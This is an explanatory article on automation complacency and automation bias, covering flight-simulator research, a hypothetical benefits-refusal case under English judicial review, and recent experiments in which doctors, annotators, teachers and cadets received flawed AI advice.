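# Automation complacency and automation bias: how AI errors pass through human decision-makers into unlawful decisions

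## What automation complacency, automation bias and an unlawful decision are

Automation complacency and automation bias are two ways people rely too much on the automated systems that assist them. Research on automation bias began with aircraft cockpits and later extended to medicine, the military and bail hearings. Government offices are a newer setting, where over-reliance can have legal consequences because an official who signs a decision is responsible for it even if software helped produce it.

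In a hypothetical case, an official in a benefits office has to decide a claim for housing support. Fraud-detection software has given the claim a risk score of "high" because an employer's return shows more income than the claimant declared. In a letter further down the file, the employer corrects the return. The official sees the score, refuses the claim and signs the refusal.

Perhaps she skipped the file because she had found no problems with the last few hundred scores. That would be automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its real error rate warrants because one assumes it works. Researchers usually treat complacency as reduced monitoring and look for it in the detection rate, the share of the system's errors that the human checker catches. The habit can go unnoticed and do no harm for months while the scores are correct.

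Automation bias means relying too heavily on an automated output and too little on other available evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it in 1996 as the tendency to use a machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and the official in the example takes one by relying on the word "high" instead of reading the file. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) write in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* that the 1996 definition is still widely used.

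Automation complacency and automation bias overlap. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that attention plays a central role in each. An official can easily show both at once, and nobody could tell from the signed refusal alone which had affected the decision.

### Errors of commission and omission

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments with Mosier, divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on an automated output that is wrong, as the official does when she refuses the claim. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. If the same software also flags claimants who qualify for a disability supplement but misses one, an official who then awards only the basic sum has made an omission error.

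Parasuraman and Manzey linked these errors to whether software recommends actions or alerts people to things that need attention. People who follow a bad recommendation make commission errors, and people who wait for an alert that never comes make omission errors. Alerts can also lead to commission errors, as when someone obeys a false alarm. The distinction between commission and omission matters to lawyers because a commission error usually leaves the bad output on file, where the claimant may be able to find it, while an omission error may leave nothing on file.

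### Evidence never opened and evidence overridden

Definitions of automation bias differ on how the person treated contrary evidence. Mosier and Skitka's definition fits someone who stopped looking for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, defines automation bias as over-reliance on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information", which fits someone who saw the contrary evidence but was not persuaded by it.

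*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, *Philosophy & Technology*, 2026) treats these as two types. In weak automation bias, a person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, as when the official never opens the file. In strong automation bias, the person knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway, as when the official reads the employer's letter, finds it convincing and still refuses because the score is high.

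The authors attach different blame to weak and strong automation bias. Weak automation bias is negligence. The official meant no harm, but she had access to the letter and her job required her to read it, so she should have known better. They call strong automation bias epistemic deference, which means treating another agent's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of where it comes from. Here the official lacks a proper justification, though she was not careless. "The letter looked right, but the system is usually right" is a reason to trust the software in general, but the claimant needs a reason that concerns the claim. Organisations keep a human in the loop (a person who reviews or approves an automated output before it takes effect) partly so that someone can give reasons specific to the case. Jovchevski and colleagues go further, arguing that in life-and-death decisions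 an error made through such deference is morally more troubling than the same error by a machine that was openly given the authority to decide.

They also argue that strong automation bias damages the official's own autonomy. If she is confident that the letter is right but still follows the system, she acts against her own belief. If she is unsure, the argument is harder to make, so they look at her behaviour over time. Someone who keeps deferring as evidence of the system's errors accumulates is no longer revising her beliefs as a self-governing person should. They accept that deferring may be rational where a system reliably outperforms people on a task that people cannot check.

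It is less clear how common the strong type is. The main illustration is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists replaced their own assessment with the AI's. In 38 of those 67, about 7% of all assisted estimates, they replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, traces this way of counting to a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues and credits it with separating automation bias from other errors of reasoning. But this method classifies cases by their outcome. The other 29 switches (43%) improved the estimate, and the pathologists had no obvious way of knowing in advance when deferring to the AI would help.

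A reviewer raised a version of this worry with Jovchevski and colleagues, suggesting that the pathologists may have lacked confidence and deferred reasonably. They reply that trust is excessive whenever it goes beyond what the system's performance justifies, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy and knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few gig workers. If he follows the software's high-risk label anyway, his lack of confidence does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the software in this case. That seems right about the loan officer, but the argument is less persuasive when a person knows only that the system sometimes errs.

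A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) is better evidence for the strong type. Players studied a partner's record, judged whether the partner would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who had judged the partner very likely to opt out, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those advised to cooperate when the advice was labelled as AI-generated. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect.

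Skitka's scenario studies suggest the opposite. She gave 70 students a written emergency in which a flight computer blamed one engine and the gauges blamed the other. The students were told how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. They made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities and levels of risk. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant also produced no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check other sources, not because they check them and discount what they find. However, answers clustered at −0.33 and +0.33, so some students did lean towards the computer. The questionnaire also set both readings side by side, which spared the students the work that an official with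 a long file has to do. Still, the weak type seems the better first guess when an official signs something that the file does not support.

### What falls outside automation bias

Some failures to catch a machine's error are neither automation complacency nor automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues require contrary evidence that a person with the right expertise could realistically have recognised. If the employer's letter sits in another department's archive, or if the official has ninety seconds per claim, checking the output against its sources takes too much time and effort (the "verification cost" is too high), and the fault lies mainly with whoever arranged the work. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this to Lavender, an Israeli military system that generated lists of potential targets in Gaza, where analysts reportedly spent only seconds on some names. They class the resulting killings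 as wrongful use of the system rather than automation bias, to the extent that the analysts had no reasonable time to verify.

Using software for self-protection can look much like overtrusting it. The article cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour well but preferred to use them anyway, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk attached to their decisions.

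Confirmation bias, by contrast, is the tendency to read new information, whatever its source, as support for a view already held. If the official suspected the claimant from the start and would have relied just as readily on an anonymous tip from a neighbour, the software explains little about the decision. Automation bias and confirmation bias can also combine, as when people follow an algorithm mainly where it fits a stereotype they already hold, which researchers call selective adherence.

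People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring automated advice that is better than their own judgement. Parasuraman and Riley called this "disuse" in 1997, and more recent work uses the term "algorithm aversion" for people who reject an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. In one of Skitka's laboratory experiments, students with an imperfect automated aid responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without it, although the aid also caused some errors. An official who stops looking at risk scores after one bad experience may therefore make more mistakes.

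### Why a wrong decision may be lawful

Nothing so far makes the benefit refusal unlawful. A decision is unlawful if it breaks a legal rule on power, procedure, evidence, reasoning or equal treatment, and an official can be mistaken without breaking any such rule. In England and Wales, a person can challenge a public body through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body decided lawfully. *Judicial review*, a short public guide from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, describes this as a challenge to the way a body reached its decision, and says the court will not substitute the decision it thinks is correct. Someone who wants to argue that the decision itself was wrong may do better with an appeal, where one exists.

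Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, says in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that judges typically look instead at whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision lay within the official's legal powers, and whether it was within the range of reasonable responses. Officials must also take into account all the relevant considerations and no others.

Suppose the official does read the employer's letter. She puts the conflict to the employer and the claimant, listens to both, and decides that the original return is more likely to be accurate than the correction. A better official would have believed the letter, but a judicial review would probably fail because this one inquired, heard the right people and weighed the right material. The claimant could still argue that the refusal was irrational, but the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes that as a very high bar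 which challengers rarely clear. Some errors of fact can themselves be grounds for review, so the line between a mistaken decision and an unlawful one is not perfectly sharp.

Now suppose she refuses the claim on the score alone, without ever opening the file, and the claimant had too much in savings to qualify anyway. The outcome is correct, but a court may still set the refusal aside because the official neither looked into the facts nor used her own judgement. The claimant may not gain much from winning, since the public body can often make the same decision again, provided it does so lawfully.

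Courts apply these rules to automated decisions without a dedicated framework. The Law Commission recommends changes to the law of England and Wales. Its *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) notes that public law developed to hold human officials to account. It says that whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function is still an unanswered question, and that judicial review is poorly suited to scrutinising automated decisions.

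### The four links between an AI error and an unlawful decision

For an AI error to end in an unlawful decision, four things have to be true:

1. The AI output is wrong.
2. The human does not correct it.
3. The error enters the grounds of the decision.
4. A legal rule makes that a defect.

The benefit refusal can fail to meet any one of these conditions. Kazim and Tomlinson describe software that produces a wrong risk score because it leaves out a relevant factor or counts one that is irrelevant or does not exist, and an official who repeats the mistake by relying on the score. They also describe bad decisions that start from accurate outputs, such as when an official uses a score designed for one type of decision to make another. Such a decision may well be unlawful, but no AI error caused it. A wrong score may also have no effect on the decision. If the claimant had missed the deadline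 and the official refused for that reason alone, the score would not be part of the grounds.

Complacency or bias would come in when the human fails to correct the output, and the reason for that failure is hard to establish afterwards. Often a court does not need to establish it. If the reasons for the refusal ignore the employer's letter, the claimant can argue that the official overlooked a relevant consideration, and Kazim and Tomlinson point out that this argument works whether or not automation bias was the cause. A challenge to a whole system is harder, because if every claim with a "high" score is refused, the court might have to decide whether officials have become dependent on the software. The best evidence would be data on how often officials depart from it, which government may not collect or publish.

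Sales explains that in judicial review the court does not usually hear oral evidence or order the disclosure of documents, and relies instead on the public body's duty to explain the relevant facts fully and candidly. A judge can therefore set a decision aside without hearing the official describe what she read, how long she spent on it or why she believed the score. The judgment may establish that she left an AI error uncorrected, but it is weak evidence that automation bias was the reason.

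## Simulated flight experiments: less checking as automation gets better

Unlike a judge, researchers with a flight simulator can decide in advance when the automation will fail, then count how many failures the person at the controls missed. Much of what psychologists know about automation complacency and automation bias comes from these experiments.

### Worries about pilots who only watch

By 1980 engineers could automate many tasks that pilots had done by hand. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a report for NASA, Wiener and Curry (1980) asked whether engineers should do so. They accepted that automation had benefits. Terrain-strike accidents, for example, had fallen dramatically since 1974, when the United States made airlines install a device that warns crews they are too close to the ground. But they worried that crews would be left to watch for rare failures, which people are likely to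 miss.

One of their examples was the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami in December 1972. On a clear night approach, a landing-gear light failed to come on. With the autopilot holding 2,000 feet, the captain and first officer took the lamp out to check it and had trouble putting it back. Nobody noticed that the autopilot had disengaged. The aircraft descended in a slow spiral into the ground, although the instruments showed that it was losing height and an altitude alert sounded in the cockpit.

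Wiener and Curry also quoted an airline training manager who noticed "a tendency to breed inactivity or complacency" in good first officers after eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. When these officers moved to the older Boeing 707 to train as captains, the airline had to double their en-route training. This is one manager's impression, and the crew near Miami were distracted by the lamp as well as relying on the autopilot, so neither example shows how much less people check because a machine is helping them.

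The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge turned the worry into a general argument, mostly about industrial plants, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer who thinks people are unreliable, she argued, automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator to watch the result. But even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. The operator is poorly suited to this, because people do not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

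Bainbridge also argues that a computer may take more factors into account than a person can, and faster, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant uses the computer because human judgement was not good enough, she concludes, "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." This applies less to the benefits official with a risk score and an employer's letter, who could check the score if she had time to read the file. Wiener later argued that the usual advice to make people monitors of automatic devices needed rethinking, and that pilots should return to a more active role.

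### Missed failures when reliability never changes

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch.

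For some participants, the routine's reliability (the percentage of malfunctions it detected) stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than the changing-reliability group. When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or changing.

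In this experiment, complacency occurred only when other work competed for attention and the automation's reliability stayed constant. The experiment mainly compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant condition included both a poor automated routine and a good one. The result fits the idea that people check less as automation gets better, but it does not show that every gain in accuracy reduces checking.

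Later experiments varied how much of the work the automation did. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, writes that the more of a task people hand over, the more they gain when the automation is right and the more they lose when it fails. In one experiment, people steered a simulated robotic arm with the help of either a guidance line or an autopilot that followed the line. The guidance was correct on the first six runs, but on the seventh, wrong coordinates led the arm into a table. The autopilot produced better results than the guidance line alone on the first six runs and worse results on the seventh. Wickens adds that people respond particularly badly to the first failure because nothing has prepared them for it.

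### Students and pilots who followed a wrong instruction

An experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 1999, included a group that worked without automation, which is needed to find out whether the automation itself causes missed errors. In the version that Skitka reported to NASA, 80 students flew eight simulated trials. They kept their aircraft on a moving target with a joystick, and pressed buttons when it passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

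The aid did not announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The aided group still had the better total score. On the 88 events where the aid was right, students with it responded correctly to 83.03 and students without it to 71.85. Subtracting these from the totals gives scores of 5.64 with the aid and 11.83 without it on the twelve events where it was wrong. The aid therefore led to about eleven more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. If those rates of gain and loss had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being useful at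 around 20 wrong events in 100, though students with such a poor aid might have watched their gauges more closely.

On average, these students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt it let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) gives one explanation, social loafing, which is the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. On this view, people treat the computer as a teammate and so put in less effort themselves.

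Professional pilots have more training than students and more reason to be careful. In *Automation Bias*, first published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who flew "glass cockpits", in which screens replace many of the traditional dials. According to Aviation Today, the pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Beforehand, the researchers reminded them that they could check five other indicators of an engine fire. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

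One could defend them by arguing that losing a healthy engine may be less dangerous than ignoring a real fire, but the pilots had weighed those risks themselves and reached the opposite conclusion, at least on paper.

Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, so it may just mean that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. An official could similarly be honest but wrong in remembering that they had checked a file.

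Skitka's group then tested whether a second person would help by running 144 students, some alone and some in pairs, through a shorter version of the simulation. Having a partner made no difference to the number of errors. Neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction from the aid, or telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of automation error to students helped somewhat. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

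### How attention explains both effects

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency and bias with a single model of attention. The model starts with three factors that affect how readily someone leaves automation unchecked: the person's attitudes, the situation, and the automation itself. A confident user with a heavy workload and a consistent system is likely to check little.

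When several tasks compete for attention, such a person gives more of it to the manual tasks and less to the automated one. They look at the underlying information less often, or look without taking it in, like Bainbridge's operators copying numbers into a log. Usually the automation is right and nothing bad happens, so checking seems even less necessary and they do less of it the next time. When the automation does fail, they are not attending to the information that would reveal the failure, and they make an omission or commission error.

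Wickens uses a simple formula for where people look, which shows why a better system gets less attention:

Likelihood of looking = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much a source of information stands out. Effort is what it takes to get to it, expectancy is how likely the person thinks something is to happen there, and value is how much the information matters to the task. The employer's letter in the benefits file has low salience and takes effort to find. After several hundred correct scores, the official hardly expects the letter to contradict the next score, so only its value gives her a reason to look. As the software improves, expectancy falls further, although an error would be just as serious for the claimant.

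Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Under the model, this may be because people practicing with automation that works mostly learn that they can skip checks without consequence. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since the students who learned about automation errors made fewer commission errors but still made many.

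These findings may not apply to someone working through one file at a time. Parasuraman and Manzey connect complacency with multitasking, and in the 1993 experiment it disappeared when people had only one task. But Lyell and Coiera's systematic review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found automation bias in single tasks too. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the automated output was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera concluded that bias is associated with how much thinking a decision demands and does not depend on multitasking. On this account, difficulty in verifying output can have the same effect as a second task. The evidence has gaps, since few of the studies they reviewed reported whether the difference from a control group was statistically significant.

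Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi later studied verification directly, in an experiment on prescribing medicines with computerised decision support. People with the support spent a smaller share of their time viewing the information they could have used to check a prescription. When the support was wrong, those who verified less made more prescribing errors. Prescribing is closer to benefits office work than flying is, because the prescriber has a recommendation on the screen and can find any evidence against it in a few clicks.

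### When a better system produces more wrong decisions

If people check less as a system improves, they can lose some or all of the benefit of the improvement. Ignoring for now any correct outputs that people reject by mistake, the number of wrong decisions is:

Wrong decisions = cases × AI error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a year (all figures here are invented). Its old AI software gets 2% of claims wrong, and officials catch 70% of the errors. Of the 200 errors, officials catch 140, and the other 60 become wrong decisions. The office then buys software with an error rate of 1%. Officials come to trust it and catch only 20% of its errors, so 80 of the 100 errors become wrong decisions, a third more than before, even though the new software makes half as many errors.

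| AI error rate | Detection rate | AI errors | Errors caught | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| 1% | 70% | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| 1% | 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 1% | 20% | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

A better system leads to fewer wrong decisions as long as the share of errors that people miss grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. Here the error rate halves, so the share missed, which was 30%, has to stay below 60%, and officials must still catch more than 40% of the errors. If the new software's error rate is below 0.6%, it leads to fewer wrong decisions even if nobody checks anything, because it makes fewer errors in total than the 60 that officials missed with the old software.

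Software developers tend to fix the obvious mistakes first, and the errors that remain may be harder to spot. Officials could therefore catch a smaller share of errors even if they put as much effort into checking as before.

Checking also has a cost that the formula leaves out. Officials sometimes override an output that was correct, and since most outputs are correct, even a low rate of such overrides adds up:

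Wrong overrides = cases × (1 − AI error rate) × wrong-override rate

If suspicious officials wrongly override 1% of the old software's 9,800 correct outputs, they add 98 wrong decisions, for a total of 158. If they wrongly override only 0.2% of the new software's 9,900 correct outputs, they add about 20, for a total of about 100. The office then makes fewer wrong decisions with the new software even though officials miss four-fifths of its errors, so comparing detection rates alone would lead to the wrong conclusion.

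Ignoring a correct warning can be as dangerous as following a false one. Wiener and Curry describe an airliner whose captain continued a landing approach despite three warnings from the ground proximity system. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above the proper speed and ran off the far end, seriously injuring one person. Investigators blamed the captain's complete lack of awareness of the aircraft's speed and descent. Pilots often complained about false alarms from the same kind of system, and a crew that has heard many of them may pay less attention to a real warning.

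### The reply that less checking is rational

If software is right 99% of the time, it may make sense to spend less effort checking it than if it were right 98% of the time. Checking is worthwhile when its expected benefit exceeds its cost:

AI error rate × chance that a check finds the error × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a check costs £10 of staff time and finds 80% of the errors, and that each wrong refusal does £1,000 of harm. At an error rate of 2%, a check prevents £16 of harm on average, so the office should do it. At 1%, it prevents only £8, less than it costs, and the office would do better to spend the time elsewhere. An official who stops checking every file at that point is responding sensibly to better software.

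This calculation works for an office only if it includes the harm that wrong refusals do to claimants. An office that considers only its own budget will stop checking too early, because it pays for the staff time while claimants suffer from the wrong refusals. A favourable average also does not determine what the law requires an official to find out about a particular claim.

Following a wrong output can also be reasonable at the time. Wiener and Curry describe a crew whose control column began to shake during take-off from Denver, warning that the aircraft was about to stall. Airspeed and pitch looked normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings on take-off before. With a split second to decide, they aborted the take-off, and the aircraft overran the runway. The warning was false, so judged by its outcome, the decision was a commission error. Yet Wiener and Curry thought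 the pilots probably had little choice but to treat the warning as real.

Some researchers distrust the usual terms for this reason. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that terms such as "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make errors with computer support, and so encourage organisations to respond with training or new procedures that leave some of the causes untouched. Similarly, according to *Complacency*, an entry in the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, critics of that word call it a folk model, a big word that seems to explain an accident without breaking down its causes.

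To separate complacency from rational trust, researchers need a standard for how much checking was appropriate, because a missed error alone does not show that someone checked too little. Skitka's experiment comes close to supplying one. The gauges and map were always right, so students could always find the correct answer by looking at them. Looking took attention away from the joystick task, which might have justified relying on the aid. But the aided students did no better at that task than the others and did not find the experiment any easier. They also believed that the aid was wrong nearly one time in five, so their heavy reliance on it is hard to explain as rational trust. The pilots in the engine-fire study likewise fell short of a standard they endorsed in a questionnaire.

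A missed error in an office is much weaker evidence of complacency than one in a simulated flight experiment. If managers tell officials to check one claim in ten, about nine-tenths of the software's errors will get through even if every official follows the instruction exactly. To judge whether the officials were complacent, one would need to know how often the software is wrong, whether the file would have revealed the error, and how long checking would have taken. An office could measure how often officials detect errors by planting known ones among the real outputs. Bainbridge warned that a related idea, making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, would lead them to stop trusting it. Officials who stopped trusting their software would probably override more correct outputs.

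## Experiments with AI advice: doctors, annotators, cadets and graders

In the flight simulators, students and pilots could check the automation against instruments. AI now gives advice on questions that no instrument can answer, such as what illness a patient has or what mark a piece of schoolwork deserves. Recent experiments support the older finding that people, including experts, make more mistakes when an automated recommendation is wrong. The experiments' results differ on whether people follow advice from an AI more readily than advice from a person.

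None of these experiments tested the newest models. The doctors in one trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and in several other experiments the researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves. The results therefore show how people respond to an error, but provide little evidence of how often a current system makes one.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers offered half the physicians unaltered recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

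*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them.

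No group in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the trial does not show that flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Some of the 14 points may reflect help that the second group did not get, although evidence on how much such help improves diagnosis is mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. It also cites 2026 reviews in which doctors assisted by language models did better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis.

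In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue samples, first without AI and then, two weeks later, on the same images with an AI's estimates on the screen. On the half they judged without a time limit, their average error was 13.6 percentage points without the AI and 11.7 with it. On the other half, which they had to judge within ten seconds, it was 15.3 without the AI and 12.2 with it. The AI improved accuracy overall, even though 7% of the assisted estimates went from right to wrong.

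"Right" here meant on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. The countdown did not make harmful switches more common: there were 19 in 280 estimates both with and without it. The estimates after those switches were off by 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it, but 19 cases in each condition are too few for a firm conclusion. No group repeated the task without AI, and experts often disagree about tumour-cell percentages, so some of the switches may be ordinary inconsistency.

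A count of switches also misses smaller movements. Anchoring is the tendency of a piece of information, often a number, to pull a person's judgement towards it. To measure it, the researchers fitted a model to all 560 assisted estimates:

Assisted estimate = constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

When the AI's estimate was ten points higher, the pathologist's final estimate was about 4.4 points higher on average. Pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. The paper cites research suggesting that it is generally rational to give independent, well-intentioned advice about half the weight, but the pathologists also moved towards the AI's estimate, to a lesser extent, when it was worse than their own.

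An official calculating how much a claimant owes could likewise move part of the way towards the software's wrong figure. The final sum would match neither that figure nor the official's own calculation, so the claimant would have trouble detecting the software's influence from the file.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a far lower rate of harmful switches than 7%. In a trial with 5,264 AI-assisted observations, pathologists were led into error by adopting a wrong AI answer in 12 (0.2%) and went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 477 (9.1%). The difference between 0.2% and 7% doesn't mean that these pathologists were 35 times less likely to accept an AI error, because both rates count every assisted decision, including those where the AI was right. A more accurate AI therefore lowers the rate even if people accept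 every error it makes, and in the tumour-cell experiment only about half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate. The rate at which people detect AI errors has to be calculated from the wrong outputs alone.

Experience offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. More experienced pathologists also relied less on the AI in the tumour-cell experiment, but relying less on it can mean ignoring good advice as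 well as bad.

### Errors that people catch and errors they let through

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, tested 2,784 online workers in the United States on a task closer to office work. Each worker looked at ten tables from company reports and judged whether an AI had picked out the right figure for greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, where four of the figures were wrong.

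Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect. The others also had to enter the correct figure, and they marked fewer figures as incorrect and let more errors through. A benefits office can create the same incentive if its officials can accept a risk score with one click but have to justify in writing any departure from it.

The extra work did not make the workers less accurate overall. Those who had to enter corrections were right 68% of the time and the others 66%, because the first group also rejected fewer correct figures. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences between the workers, the two groups were about equally accurate. In a benefits office, accepting a wrong "high" score harms the claimant, whereas rejecting a correct one may cost the public money. An office could therefore report stable accuracy while more claimants lost money they were entitled to.

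Workers caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit, and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of errors that required understanding the rules on which figures counted, although the rules were on every screen. In another table, only 21% of workers accepted a correct figure when recognising it as correct required knowing two ways of reporting emissions from purchased electricity.

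Those last two results seem to come more from a lack of knowledge than from trust in a machine. Beck and colleagues could not separate the two because they had no group that did the task without suggestions. The distinction may not matter much to a claimant, because an official who would notice a mistyped income could still miss that the software had applied the wrong regulation.

Workers with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. This is surprising because people in the flight experiments adjusted their checking to the automation's record, but three tables may be too few to change how people check.

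### Whether people defer more to an AI than to a person

A doctor or an annotator who follows wrong AI advice might have followed the same advice from a colleague just as readily. To test this, researchers have to give people identical advice and vary only its stated source.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, already marked 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so a fair mark was easy to work out. The 5 was too harsh for some exercises, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for the others, which had one correct answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, then asked each teacher to give their own mark.

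When the 5 was too harsh, teachers' marks were an average of 1.39 points away from the fair mark if they thought the 5 came from a colleague, and 1.59 points away if they thought it came from an AI. The second average is 14% higher, but Goulas and colleagues' regression puts the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.39. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* says that people are less likely to correct mistakes they believe an AI has made, but this was true only of the harsh marks.

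A wrongful benefit refusal is more like a harsh mark than a lenient one, so this result is a bad sign for claimants if it holds outside schools. But the label accounts for only a small part of the problem, since teachers missed the fair mark by well over a point even when they thought a colleague had given the 5.

Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the label's effect to how teachers perceived the AI's ability and responsibility. This explanation is hard to assess because teachers on average rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, and gave those ratings only after deciding on a mark.

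An experiment on identifying aircraft found no such effect. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, of similar age, who had attended university. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

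The public changed their answers about one percentage point more often for the AI than for the analyst, and the cadets less than half a point more often. Neither difference was statistically significant. But the cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training. The AI label may still have a small effect, since the differences between types of adviser were significant in the full survey of 9,000 adults from which the 702 came.

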